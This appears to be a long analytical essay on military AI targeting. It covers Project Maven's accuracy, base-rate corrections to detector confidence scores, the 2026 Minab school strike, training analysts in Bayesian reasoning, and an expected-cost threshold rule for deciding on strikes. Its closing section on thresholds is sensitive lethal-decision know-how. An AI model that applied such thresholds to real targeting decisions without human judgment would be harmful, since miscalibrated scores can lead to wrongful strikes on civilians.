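The public figures on Maven show how much accuracy varies with conditions. In 2024 Pentagon data, which Military Times still quoted in March 2026, Maven's accuracy was about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and it fell below 30 percent in bad weather. Military Times gives no figure for analysts in bad weather, so the gap could be wider or narrower in those conditions. The phrase "correctly identified" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Maven found 60 percent of the real objects or that 60 percent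 of the boxes it drew were right, and an operator looking at a box needs the second number.

Some older figures come from reviews of journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 history of the project. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the detections were wrong when the project first used its models in Somalia to search drone video. Another review, *Point, click, destroy*, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

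Much the same happened in Ukraine in early 2022. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the models weren't adapted to snow or tanks. American teams gathered more satellite images and had the models retrained overnight. By May, Kraus writes, the XVIII Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, with 267 on its busiest day. That number suggests that fresh data restored much of the models' lost performance, though it isn't an accuracy rate.

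In an interview for Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson describes models for small unmanned boats that sometimes lost track of a ship when ocean spray hit the camera. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets on the front because of camouflage.

Recent official descriptions are vaguer. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says only that Maven's models have "high accuracy", so the 2024 comparison seems to be the latest public one. An instructor can use it to show that bad weather may halve a system's accuracy, but not to show how accurate Maven is today.

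### When targets are rarer than in the test

The share of right answers can change even if every vehicle looks the same as it did in the test. Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of targets than the field does, because developers need many examples of launchers to measure how well the model finds them. In the field, launchers may be a small fraction of what the detector examines.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, and the detector gives a score of 0.90 to 90 of the launchers and 10 of the others. The score is calibrated, since 90 of those 100 detections are right. The detector then searches a region where 100 of 2,000 objects, or 5 percent, are launchers. If it scores each kind of object as before, it gives 0.90 to 9 of the 100 launchers (9 percent) and 19 of the 1,900 others (1 percent). Only 9 of those 28 detections, or 32 percent, are right.

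The general correction uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = stated odds × (field prior odds / test prior odds)

The formula comes from Bayes's rule, which multiplies the prior odds (the base rate expressed as odds) by the strength of the evidence. Dividing the stated odds by the test's prior odds leaves only the strength of the evidence in the image, and multiplying by the field's prior odds applies that evidence to the new region. For the launcher, the stated odds are 0.90/0.10, or 9. The test's prior odds are 0.50/0.50, or 1, and the field's are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The new odds are about 0.47, which converts to a probability of 0.47/1.47, or 0.32 again.

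The table applies the correction to a detector that was calibrated on a test set of half launchers.

| Score on the screen | Launchers are 5% of objects | Launchers are 1% | Launchers are 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

If one object in a thousand is a launcher, a detection scored at 0.999 has only a 50 percent chance of being correct. Correcting for the base rate can also raise a score. In a missile garrison where 80 percent of the vehicles are launchers, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.97. People tend to neglect base rates even when told the figures, so it makes sense for software to make this correction wherever it can.

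The formula assumes that only the proportion of launchers has changed, and that launchers and other vehicles look as they did in the test. If the other vehicles in the test were mostly cars and those in the region are mostly fuel trucks, which look more like launchers, more than 19 of the 1,900 will probably score 0.90, and the true figure will be below 0.32. Snow also breaks the assumption, because it changes how vehicles look.

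Someone also has to estimate the field base rate, which may be what the search was supposed to find out. If the staff can say only that between 2 and 10 percent of the objects are launchers, a score of 0.90 could mean a probability anywhere from 0.16 to 0.50. A running tally of checked detections may work better. If analysts have checked the last 100 detections scored near 0.90 in this region and confirmed 30 of them, then 30 percent is the figure to use, whatever caused the drop. The tally depends on accurate checks, though, and the unit has to start a new one when it moves.

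A drop in the base rate from 50 percent to about 3.6 percent could by itself explain the Air Force model's scores, because it would turn a calibrated 90 percent into 25 percent. Simpson blamed the training data and may well have been right, but the two numbers alone don't show which explanation is correct.

A confidence figure that is reassuring for one detection can also be misleading for a long list. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection model that is right on 95 percent of images. If an item takes 30 images and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5 percent. By the same arithmetic, a commander who approves 30 targets, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.95, has probably approved at least one that is wrong.

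### Stale data and the Minab school strike

A confidence score can't account for a mistake someone made before the data reached the model. The same is true of simpler machines. In the Hendrix interview, Manson recounts a 2001 strike that US forces in Afghanistan called in using a device that ran out of battery. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own location, and the missile hit the Americans. The coordinates were accurate as the position of the device, so a figure for their precision would not have revealed the mistake.

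On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168. The fullest public account of the causes comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an internal Pentagon inquiry.

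The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images showed walls and separate entrances dividing the two by about 2017, and a football field and painted play areas by 2018. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not update its entry in the main database, which still listed it as a Guard facility in 2026.

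According to a New York Times report cited by The Free Press Journal, targeting officials had relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 images that reportedly showed it. The officials may have used older or coarser images than the report implies, or misread the ones they had.

The pace of the campaign left little time to recheck targets. The New Indian Express reports that after negotiations with Iran collapsed, planners had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and it did not review the site. Even if every database entry had a 99 percent chance of being right, a list of 1,000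 targets would still contain about ten mistakes.

Accounts differ on what part AI played. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, Semafor, March 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human intelligence work. They think the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision to compare new images with old ones, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. That is speculation, although the school had a website that a simple internet search might have found.

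Bloomberg's sources also cite the outdated entry first, but they add over-reliance on Maven. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence. In a reply to Bloomberg, quoted in The Free Press Journal, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence pointed to its software as the cause. People familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality, but said users can come to expect more of a system than its contract specifies.

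These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People let the entry go out of date, and some of their colleagues may have relied on Maven to flag it. No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express cites Washington Post reporting that Maven helped to generate and prioritise targets in the campaign, but nobody has established what it did with this one, though the inquiry's report might. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the inquiry's report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on, though other officials had called it all but complete for months.

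None of these accounts mentions a model's score for the site, and even a well-calibrated score might not have helped. A detector that scored the site 0.98 for "building" would have been right, but the staff were wrong about what the building was for, which they had taken from the database. They remained confident after several reviews, but if all the reviewers relied on the same entry, their agreement added little evidence. The staff needed to ask how old the newest image was and whether anyone had compared it with the entry. Staff who believe the software makes that comparison have less reason to make it themselves.

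### Plans and forecasts

In Minab, someone could at least have checked whether the building was a school, but staff who ask a language model for a plan often have nothing to check it against. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) accepts validation and calibration as grounds for trusting a model that identifies vehicles, because operators can in principle check its identifications. He finds these measures least helpful when a system produces plans, predictions or assessments of enemy intent. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, since the best available plan may fail and one that rested on a coincidence in the data may work.

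Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty*. The location of an enemy's launchers is a puzzle because it has a right answer that more data can bring the staff closer to. What the enemy commander intends to do after losing them is a mystery that more data won't settle.

Suppose a model rates a river-crossing plan as 70 percent likely to succeed. To check that figure, someone would need a record of many plans rated at 70 percent and how often they succeeded. The force will carry out only one plan, against an enemy who reacts to it, and won't learn how the rejected ones would have gone. The staff may not even agree on whether getting across but losing half the vehicles counts as success.

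Pfaff proposes that commanders and staffs judge "fit" instead, asking in every decision cycle whether the people and the software together notice what matters, explain it plausibly and revise the explanation when events contradict it. These criteria are a fair description of a good staff, but the commentary reports no test of whether staffs can assess them reliably.

The line between puzzles and mysteries may also be less firm than it sounds. A plan contains many checkable claims, such as the load limit of a bridge or the time a battalion needs to cross it. A forecast that the enemy's reserve brigade will move within 24 hours either comes true or doesn't, so a developer could score a few hundred such forecasts the same way as detections. A staff could then use tested probabilities for those parts and treat the 70 percent for the whole plan as an opinion.

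### Better training or better design

Teaching people to read scores may seem futile if a score's meaning depends on the weather, the base rate and the age of a database. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, makes this objection in *Military AI*, writing that "no training reliably calibrates a person against a number whose meaning shifts with context". A score of 87 percent looks the same on the screen whether or not the case resembles anything in the system's testing. If an operator defers to it, the machine has in effect made the decision, even though the operator formally approved it.

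Oktenli would require systems to show, with every score, the conditions under which that score is valid and whether the present case meets them. If it doesn't, or if calibrated confidence is too low for the stakes, the system's authority to act on its own would shrink automatically and a person would decide. A buyer can write that requirement into a contract and audit it, but can't do so with an instruction to trust the system appropriately.

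Much of this is persuasive. Software can apply the base-rate formula more dependably than a tired watch officer, and a designer can make it withhold a desert-tested score when the image shows snow. Tomsett and colleagues give another reason, which is that analysts in a coalition may get no chance to learn where a partner's model tends to fail. But whether training can work is an empirical question, and Oktenli cites no trial of it. Oktenli mentions studies in which people deferred to confident advice that was right only half the time. These studies show that deference is a problem, but not that training can't reduce it.

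The proposed design also depends on the system detecting when its own confidence is unreliable, and the system will miss some of the conditions that matter. Tomsett and colleagues give an example that they admit is contrived. An analyst is watching a camera feed when a model labels an enemy vehicle, and an on-screen explanation shows that the model relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that this enemy uses several patterns and doesn't match them to particular vehicles, so the label may be wrong. But the image itself may be ordinary, and then the system would not start an automatic handover.

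Later the camera picks up a vehicle in a new pattern unknown to the analyst. The model reports high epistemic uncertainty because nothing in its training data looked like this, and the warning protects an analyst who had no other reason for doubt. An explanation alone could have misled the analyst, since explanations may be meaningless for images so far from the training data. The software's warning catches the error here, as the analyst's knowledge did in the earlier case, so a team that gave up either would be worse off.

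Minab is a harder case for the design argument because, as far as is publicly known, people already had the authority to approve or reject the target. Passing the decision back to them would have changed little, because they believed the same outdated entry. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

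Handing decisions back to operators also has drawbacks. In a snowstorm, every image may fall outside the tested conditions, and a 20-person cell with 72 seconds for each decision would have to judge them all unaided. Pfaff, citing work by John Zerilli and colleagues, notes that people pay less attention to systems that rarely fail. Operators who get used to warnings in doubtful cases may stop examining cases without one, including those where the system has made an error it can't detect.

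Operators therefore need to learn where their tools fail, even if the software does the arithmetic. In the Hendrix interview, Manson draws that lesson from the 2001 strike and says forces too often learn about the worst cases in the field. Pierson finds limited doctrine on how to handle confidence scores in operations. Without such doctrine, organisations fall back on manual review, which is cautious but gives operators little practice in deciding when to give a score weight.

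Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter, these functions have already identified some anomalies. Public accounts don't specify which records the functions can search. If they can't reach a note like the one from 2019, which was in a system not linked to the main database, an analyst who knows about that system will still have to check it.

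## How people misread probabilities and which teaching helps

An operator can misread a detector's score even when it comes from a recent test in the right terrain. Some people treat a probability as a yes or no, or decide after a single outcome that it was wrong. Many overlook how rare the target is. When a probability is expressed in words, two officers may take the same word to mean quite different odds. People also weigh the score against their own opinions, which they tend to hold too confidently.

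### Rounding 60 percent to yes

In War on the Rocks, Eichler and Thompson use the 2016 US presidential election as an example. Forecasters gave Hillary Clinton perhaps a 70 percent chance of winning, and many people concluded that Donald Trump, at 30 percent, could not win. Yet many patients with a 30 percent chance of surviving cancer would be hopeful. Since the probability is the same, the difference must come from what readers want and have at stake. This argument rests on examples rather than an experiment, but a soldier reading "59 percent hostile" also has a lot at stake.

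An analyst who has to give a vehicle one label should pick the likelier one, even at 60 percent, but rounding leads to errors when the staff then forget the 60 percent. If a plan works only when three independent judgments are all correct, and each is 60 percent likely to be correct, the plan's chance of working is at most 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. Anyone who has rounded each judgment to yes will see no weak point in the plan. An instructor can have trainees state both sides of every figure as counts, so that they don't forget the soldier's 41 harmless groups.

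### Judging a forecast by one outcome

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70 percent will see the other outcome three times in ten. Critics overlooked this when they said the election forecasts had failed because Trump won. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman gives a military example in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). If a general claims a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses, it is hard to tell whether the general's judgment was poor or the general was unlucky.

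A single result carries some information about which detector gives better probabilities. Suppose one detector gives a vehicle a 0.9 chance of being a launcher, another gives it 0.7, and it is a launcher. The result is only weak evidence for the first detector, which gave that outcome about 1.3 times the probability the second did. If the vehicle is a truck, the result is stronger evidence for the second detector, which gave that outcome three times the probability the first did (0.3 against 0.1). A false alarm at 0.99 is worth investigating straight away, since only one in 100 such alerts from a calibrated detector should be false.

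The accuracy of a detector's middling scores can be fairly tested only on a large group of cases. Of ten vehicles that a calibrated detector scores at 0.7, five to ten will usually be launchers. Of 100 such vehicles, 61 to 79 usually will be. An operator who gives up on a detector after two bad alerts, or stops checking it after five good ones, is mostly responding to luck.

People also keep poor records of their own results. Friedman cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts take full credit for judgments that turned out well and explain away the rest, which prevents them from learning. Eichler and Thompson point to hedge funds, where a performance coach reviews decisions with portfolio managers during both winning and losing streaks. A unit could likewise review a month of its alerts by score, not only the ones everybody remembers.

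### Twenty launchers among 1,000 vehicles

A detector examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It flags 90 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the other vehicles. How likely is a flagged vehicle to be a launcher?

If a detector scans 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them launchers, and flags 90 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the other vehicles, how likely is a flagged vehicle to be a launcher? People often answer 90 percent. But the detector flags 18 launchers and 49 other vehicles, so the probability is 18 out of 67, or about 27 percent.

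| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other vehicles | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts, or 27 percent, are real. False alarms outnumber hits because 980 cases have no launcher and only 20 have one. Flagging 5 percent of the 980 produces 49 false alarms, while flagging 90 percent of the 20 produces 18 hits. The detector is still useful because an alert raises the chance of a launcher from 2 percent to 27 percent, and no alert lowers it to 2 in 933, or about 0.2 percent.

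Professionals misread probabilities too. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) describes a classic breast-cancer screening problem. One woman in 100 has cancer, and the test detects 80 percent of cancers but gives false alarms for 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a nearly 8 percent chance of having cancer. In a 1982 study, 95 of 100 physicians gave an answer roughly ten times too high.

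When told that a detector flags 90 percent of launchers, people hear that 90 percent of flagged vehicles are launchers. Mandel calls this mistake the inverse fallacy, and it may explain part of what is usually called base-rate neglect. An earlier experiment by Villejoubert and Mandel made the two categories equally common, so that underweighting the base rate could not cause errors. Most participants still got the answers wrong, and their errors followed the pattern expected from the inverse fallacy. Telling trainees only to remember the base rate may therefore correct just part of the problem. They also need to check which group each percentage describes.

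*How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2025) lists several other errors that are common enough to have names. In the launcher problem, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives 85 percent, repeating the base rate gives 2 percent, and dividing the 18 real alerts by all 1,000 vehicles gives 1.8 percent. An instructor who recognises these numbers can tell which step a trainee missed.

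### Why counts are easier to read

The 90 percent and the 5 percent look comparable, but the first is a share of 20 vehicles and the second a share of 980. Percentages hide the sizes of those groups. Once a trainee has written down 18 and 49, the base rate is already in the numbers, and the remaining calculation is 18 / (18 + 49). With percentages, the same calculation is:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05)

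Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They still disagree about exactly why counts help, but Mandel reports broad agreement on several contributing factors, including simpler arithmetic and a clearer view of which group is part of which.

More people solve Bayesian reasoning problems when the numbers are given as counts, but most still fail. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4 percent of people solved such problems from probabilities and 24 percent from counts. Their own experiment suggests that many people fail because they translate the counts back into probabilities and get lost in the harder calculation. Managers did somewhat better on business problems. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports 19.7 percent correct answers from percentages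 and 38.8 percent from counts. Showing counts on a command system's screen should therefore help somewhat, but most users would probably still need a lesson.

### Teaching the conversion

The lesson consists of turning percentages into counts by hand. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that, among 160 gynaecologists, the share who correctly worked out what a positive mammogram meant rose from 21 percent before the training to 87 percent afterwards.

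Steib and colleagues ran a larger trial that included a control group and a delayed test. They randomly assigned 515 German law and medical students to one of four computer courses or to no course. The courses took 32 minutes on average, including a ten-minute exercise. Each test question gave three percentages and no diagram, and an answer counted as correct only if it fell within half a percentage point of the true value. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers for a student with average school mathematics grades. Before the courses, the estimate was 15 percent for every group.

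| Course | Right after | About 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Double tree, with counts | 72% | 57% |
| Probability tree, as taught in schools | 58% | 38% |
| Counts without a diagram | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square, with counts | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 26% | 25% |

The control group also improved, presumably through practice, so the double tree itself added about 46 percentage points on the day of training and 32 points eight weeks later. To draw one for the launcher problem, a trainee writes 1,000 at the top and splits it into 20 launchers and 980 other vehicles. The launchers split into 18 with an alert and 2 without, and the other vehicles into 49 with an alert and 931 without. The trainee then joins the 18 and 49 in a box of 67 alerts, the number people usually forget to work out, and the 2 and 931 in a box of 933 vehicles without alerts. Both boxes lead back to 1,000.

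The double tree also suits a force that recruits people of all school backgrounds, because students with weak mathematics grades gained about as much from it on the day of the course as those with strong ones. Memory of the method faded, which is by itself a good reason for a refresher. Right after the course, 79 percent of the double-tree group sketched the diagram with counts during the test, and eight weeks later 50 percent did.

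Earlier studies suggest that people forget how to use a formula sooner than methods based on counts or diagrams. Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, taught 113 students either Bayes's theorem or one of three table and diagram methods. The groups did equally well at first, but four weeks later the theorem group solved fewer problems than the others. Mandel describes similar experiments by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, with sessions of one to two hours. People who had learned with counts did as well after five weeks, or three months in one experiment, as they had on the day of training. In the German results, however, the probability tree, which contains no counts, worked about as well as counts without a diagram, so drawing a diagram may help as much as using counts.

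Mandel also tried the method on 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School of Military Intelligence, from junior analysts to students on a senior course. Slides from Defence R&D Canada, the defence research agency where Mandel worked, describe a 20-minute lesson of this kind. An analyst suspects that a man is an insurgent, and the man tests positive for explosive residue. Ten percent of the local population are insurgents, and 90 percent of insurgents test positive. As in the launcher problem, 90 percent is not the probability that he is an insurgent. In the 2015 experiment, most of these trainees also saw an insurgent example, which the instructor worked through with a tree of counts.

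Before and after the lesson, the trainees took a test about eight "mystery people", each a member of either group A or group B. For each person, they estimated the chance of membership in each group and then chose one. The two chances should add up to 100 percent, and the share of trainees whose estimates did so in all eight cases rose from 54 to 83 percent. More surprisingly, many trainees sometimes chose the group they had just rated less likely. The share who never did this rose from 53 to 83 percent, although the lesson had not mentioned choices. The weakest performers improved most.

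These are good results for such a short lesson, but the experiment had no control group, and the trainees took the second test immediately afterward. Groups A and B were also equally common in every problem. The results therefore show that military trainees can learn to keep their probabilities consistent, but not whether they would notice that launchers are rare.

### When the probability is a word

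An operator who has worked out a probability of 27 percent will often report it in words, which other people may take to mean different odds. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, described this danger in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 an official estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes a test in which 23 NATO officers put percentages on such phrases. They mostly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on many others.

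Intelligence services have responded with fixed scales. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US agencies, defines seven steps in its 2015 version:

| Chance | US terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance |
| 55–80% | likely, probable |
| 80–95% | very likely, highly probable |
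| 95–99% | almost certain, nearly certain |

NATO's intelligence doctrine of 2016 uses five terms: highly unlikely (under 10 percent), unlikely (10 to 40), even chance (40 to 60), likely (60 to 90) and highly likely (over 90). The two scales have different cutoffs, so the reconnaissance soldier's 59 percent is "likely" to an American analyst and an "even chance" in NATO terms. An American working in a coalition headquarters should therefore write the number next to the word. The launcher alert, at 27 percent, is "unlikely" on both scales. That is the correct word to report, though it may sound odd when the detector has just raised an alarm.

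A scale of probability terms defines what each word means, but it doesn't improve the judgment behind the word. Friedman collected 13,480 verbal estimates from national security officials, who used an older American list of terms without precise definitions. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time, and statements they gave a "remote" chance were true 12 percent of the time.

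Readers can also confuse confidence with likelihood. In US intelligence reports, likelihood refers to the event, while analytic confidence refers to how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. An analyst can have high confidence in a 50 percent likelihood, as with a coin that someone has tossed thousands of times. An analyst can also call an attack very likely with low confidence, because the judgment depends on one untested source. Directive 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

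The term "confidence score" blurs the distinction between likelihood and confidence in the evidence. If the score is calibrated, it is a likelihood, but a staff officer who hears that the system has "high confidence" may reasonably think that several good sources agree, when the score may rest on one cloudy image. It is safer to report the two separately: "The model gives this a 90 percent chance of being a launcher. We have one image and no second source, so our confidence in that figure is low."

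### Being too sure of one's own judgment

An operator who feels 90 percent sure that a vehicle is a fuel truck will be tempted to overrule a detector that puts the probability of a launcher at 70 percent. Whether overruling it is sensible depends on how often the operator is right when they feel 90 percent sure.

National security officials tend to be overconfident when they estimate probabilities. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements about military, political and economic affairs were true. When participants answered with numbers, the statements they rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of participants scored worse than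 the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

The surveys measured quick intuitions, not careful staff work, and none of the questions involved imagery. An imagery analyst may be better calibrated when identifying vehicles than a colonel is when answering questions about NATO members' defence budgets. But the pattern appeared in all 19 groups of officials, among both soldiers and civilians, so it would be rash to assume that operators are an exception.

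The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman put some questions in two opposite forms, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or ISIS more than Boko Haram, and gave each form to half the participants. The average answers to the two forms should add up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110. Asking how likely one explanation is tends to produce a high answer, so analysts should estimate several side by side. The article gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq imported before the 2003 war. American analysts took them for centrifuge parts, but they were for rockets. Similarly, an operator looking at a yellow box on a screen does better to ask whether it is a launcher, a fuel truck or something else than to ask only whether it is a launcher.

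Brief instruction about overconfidence helped. Before the survey, a random subset of the participants spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups, with a graph of those groups' results. These participants had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and 91 percent of the gain came from stating less certainty. A score of 0.274 is still worse than they would have got by answering 50 percent throughout. The participants took only one survey, so the experiment can't show whether they were any more careful a week later.

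*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested a longer course, a commercial online one of three to four hours, on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, mostly civilians. The analysts practised on quiz questions and saw how their stated confidence compared with their results. They also learned to test each estimate by choosing between two imaginary bets. One pays $1,000 if their answer is right, and the other is a wheel that pays out with the probability they have just stated. Analysts who prefer the wheel are less sure than they said and should lower the figure. The course also taught them to assume that their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

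The researchers tested the analysts on the populations of large cities before the course and again afterward, in most cases within a few days. In one task, the analysts gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true figure. Their ranges were far too narrow before the course, and it improved their calibration by about one standard deviation (d = 1.05). In the other task, they judged whether a statement was true or false and rated how sure they were. They were underconfident before the course, and it made them more so (d = 0.37). Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

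Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly taught people to be less sure, and did not make them better at telling when they were right. Friedman cites the study as evidence that training improves accuracy, which fits the results for ranges but not for true-or-false answers. Some analysts are already too cautious. Friedman also cites Mandel and Barnes, who examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident. Teaching such a unit to be less sure will make its reports worse, so it makes more sense to test people first and correct whichever error they have.

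The best evidence for lasting gains comes from forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the training that one team, the Good Judgment Project, gave to randomly chosen volunteers. The training took less than an hour and taught them to start from base rates, revise forecasts in proportion to new evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. Later versions added advice on analysing political actors.

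The volunteers then forecast events such as missile tests and ceasefires in yearly seasons of about nine months. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 10 to 12 percent better than untrained ones in the first two years and 6 to 7 percent better in the next two. They were still more accurate at the end of each season. The results cover only people who attempted more than 30 questions, and most were well-educated enthusiasts, so a class of conscripts might gain less.

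Chang and colleagues also asked trained forecasters in the fourth year which principles they had used. Forecasts that used comparison classes, meaning how often similar things have happened before, were the most accurate. The political principles showed no overall benefit. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so comparison classes may look better because they used them on easier questions. The result is still encouraging, because considering comparison classes is also the remedy for base-rate neglect. People who returned for another year without training were no more accurate than untrained newcomers, so experience alone did not help.

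### A minimum syllabus

The evidence supports a short course, which would fit into half a day with a later refresher:

1. Trainees turn a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a base rate into a double tree, and do it again within two months. A controlled trial supports this for students. For military trainees there is only Mandel's before-and-after test of a similar method.
2. Trainees answer a few dozen questions with probabilities, some easy and some hard, and see whether they were too sure or not sure enough. Tests on officials, analysts and volunteers support the exercise, provided that the instructor corrects the error each person actually makes.
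3. Before estimating anything, trainees ask how often such things occur and name at least one other explanation. The tournament training included the first habit, and Friedman's paired questions are an argument for the second.
4. Trainees learn their own force's probability terms, write the number beside the word, and report likelihood separately from the quality of the evidence. This is a recommendation based on known misreadings, not on a trial of teaching.
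5. Trainees judge a set of forecasts by score and not one at a time. This too is a recommendation, although feedback of this kind was part of the analysts' course.

Operators and commanders can do the same exercises but answer different questions. An operator needs to know that a given alert has a 27 percent chance of being real, while a commander needs to know that 49 of the 67 alerts will be false, because someone has to check them all.

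None of these trials had people read the output of a working AI system. The closest was a test question in the German course about face-recognition software that looks for banned football fans at a stadium, which has the same structure as the launcher problem. Half a percent of visitors are banned, the software catches 80 percent of them, and it gives a false alarm for 1 percent of the others, so 29 percent of its alarms are right. The law and medical students in the course did about as well on questions from the other group's field as on questions from their own, which suggests that the method carries over between subjects. But the Canadian analysts' gains did not carry over even between two tasks about the same cities.

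A quiz supplies the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, but an operator may see only a box and a score on the screen. Even someone who can draw a perfect double tree has to remember to look for the missing numbers and then find them under time pressure. In *Robust uncertainty representation in human-AI collaboration*, Cassenti and Kaplan (2021) proposed experiments on how well users understand AI uncertainty when it includes base rates, possibly with different kinds of training. A simple version would give the counting lesson to half a class and, some weeks later, show everyone the same real alerts with known answers. If the lesson carries over, the trained half should estimate the number of false alarms more accurately and choose better which alerts to check first.

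## Turning a probability into a decision

Even when an operator correctly reports that an alert has a 27 percent chance of being a launcher, the commander still has to decide what to do. That decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, which detectors don't measure.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a commander must either strike a vehicle or leave it alone, and p is the probability that it is a launcher. Striking is a mistake if the vehicle is something else, which has a probability of 1 − p. Call the cost of that mistake C_false. Holding fire is a mistake if it is a launcher, and the cost of that is C_miss. The expected cost of each choice is the chance of the mistake times its cost:

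strike: (1 − p) × C_false

hold: p × C_miss

Striking has the lower expected cost when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranged, the commander should strike only if:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the commander judges a wrongful strike nineteen times as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold for striking is 19/20, or 0.95. Only this ratio matters, so nobody has to assign a value to a life, but someone has to decide how many missed launchers are worth accepting to avoid one wrongful strike, which may be nearly as hard. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) states a version of the rule in words, saying that decision-makers may act in the fog of war once the evidence passes a certain threshold and inaction looks riskier than action.

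The rule is perhaps most useful in reverse, because any threshold p implies a ratio, p / (1 − p), between the harm of a wrongful strike and the harm of a miss. A threshold of 0.99 implies that a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a miss, and 0.90 implies 9 times as bad. Even lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 more than halves the weight the commander gives to a wrongful strike, from 19 times that of a miss to 9 times.

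This rule works only if the score is calibrated. The launcher detector's 0.95 scores were right only 80 percent of the time, so a commander who struck at that score would be acting as if a wrongful strike were four times as bad as a miss, while believing the ratio was nineteen to one.

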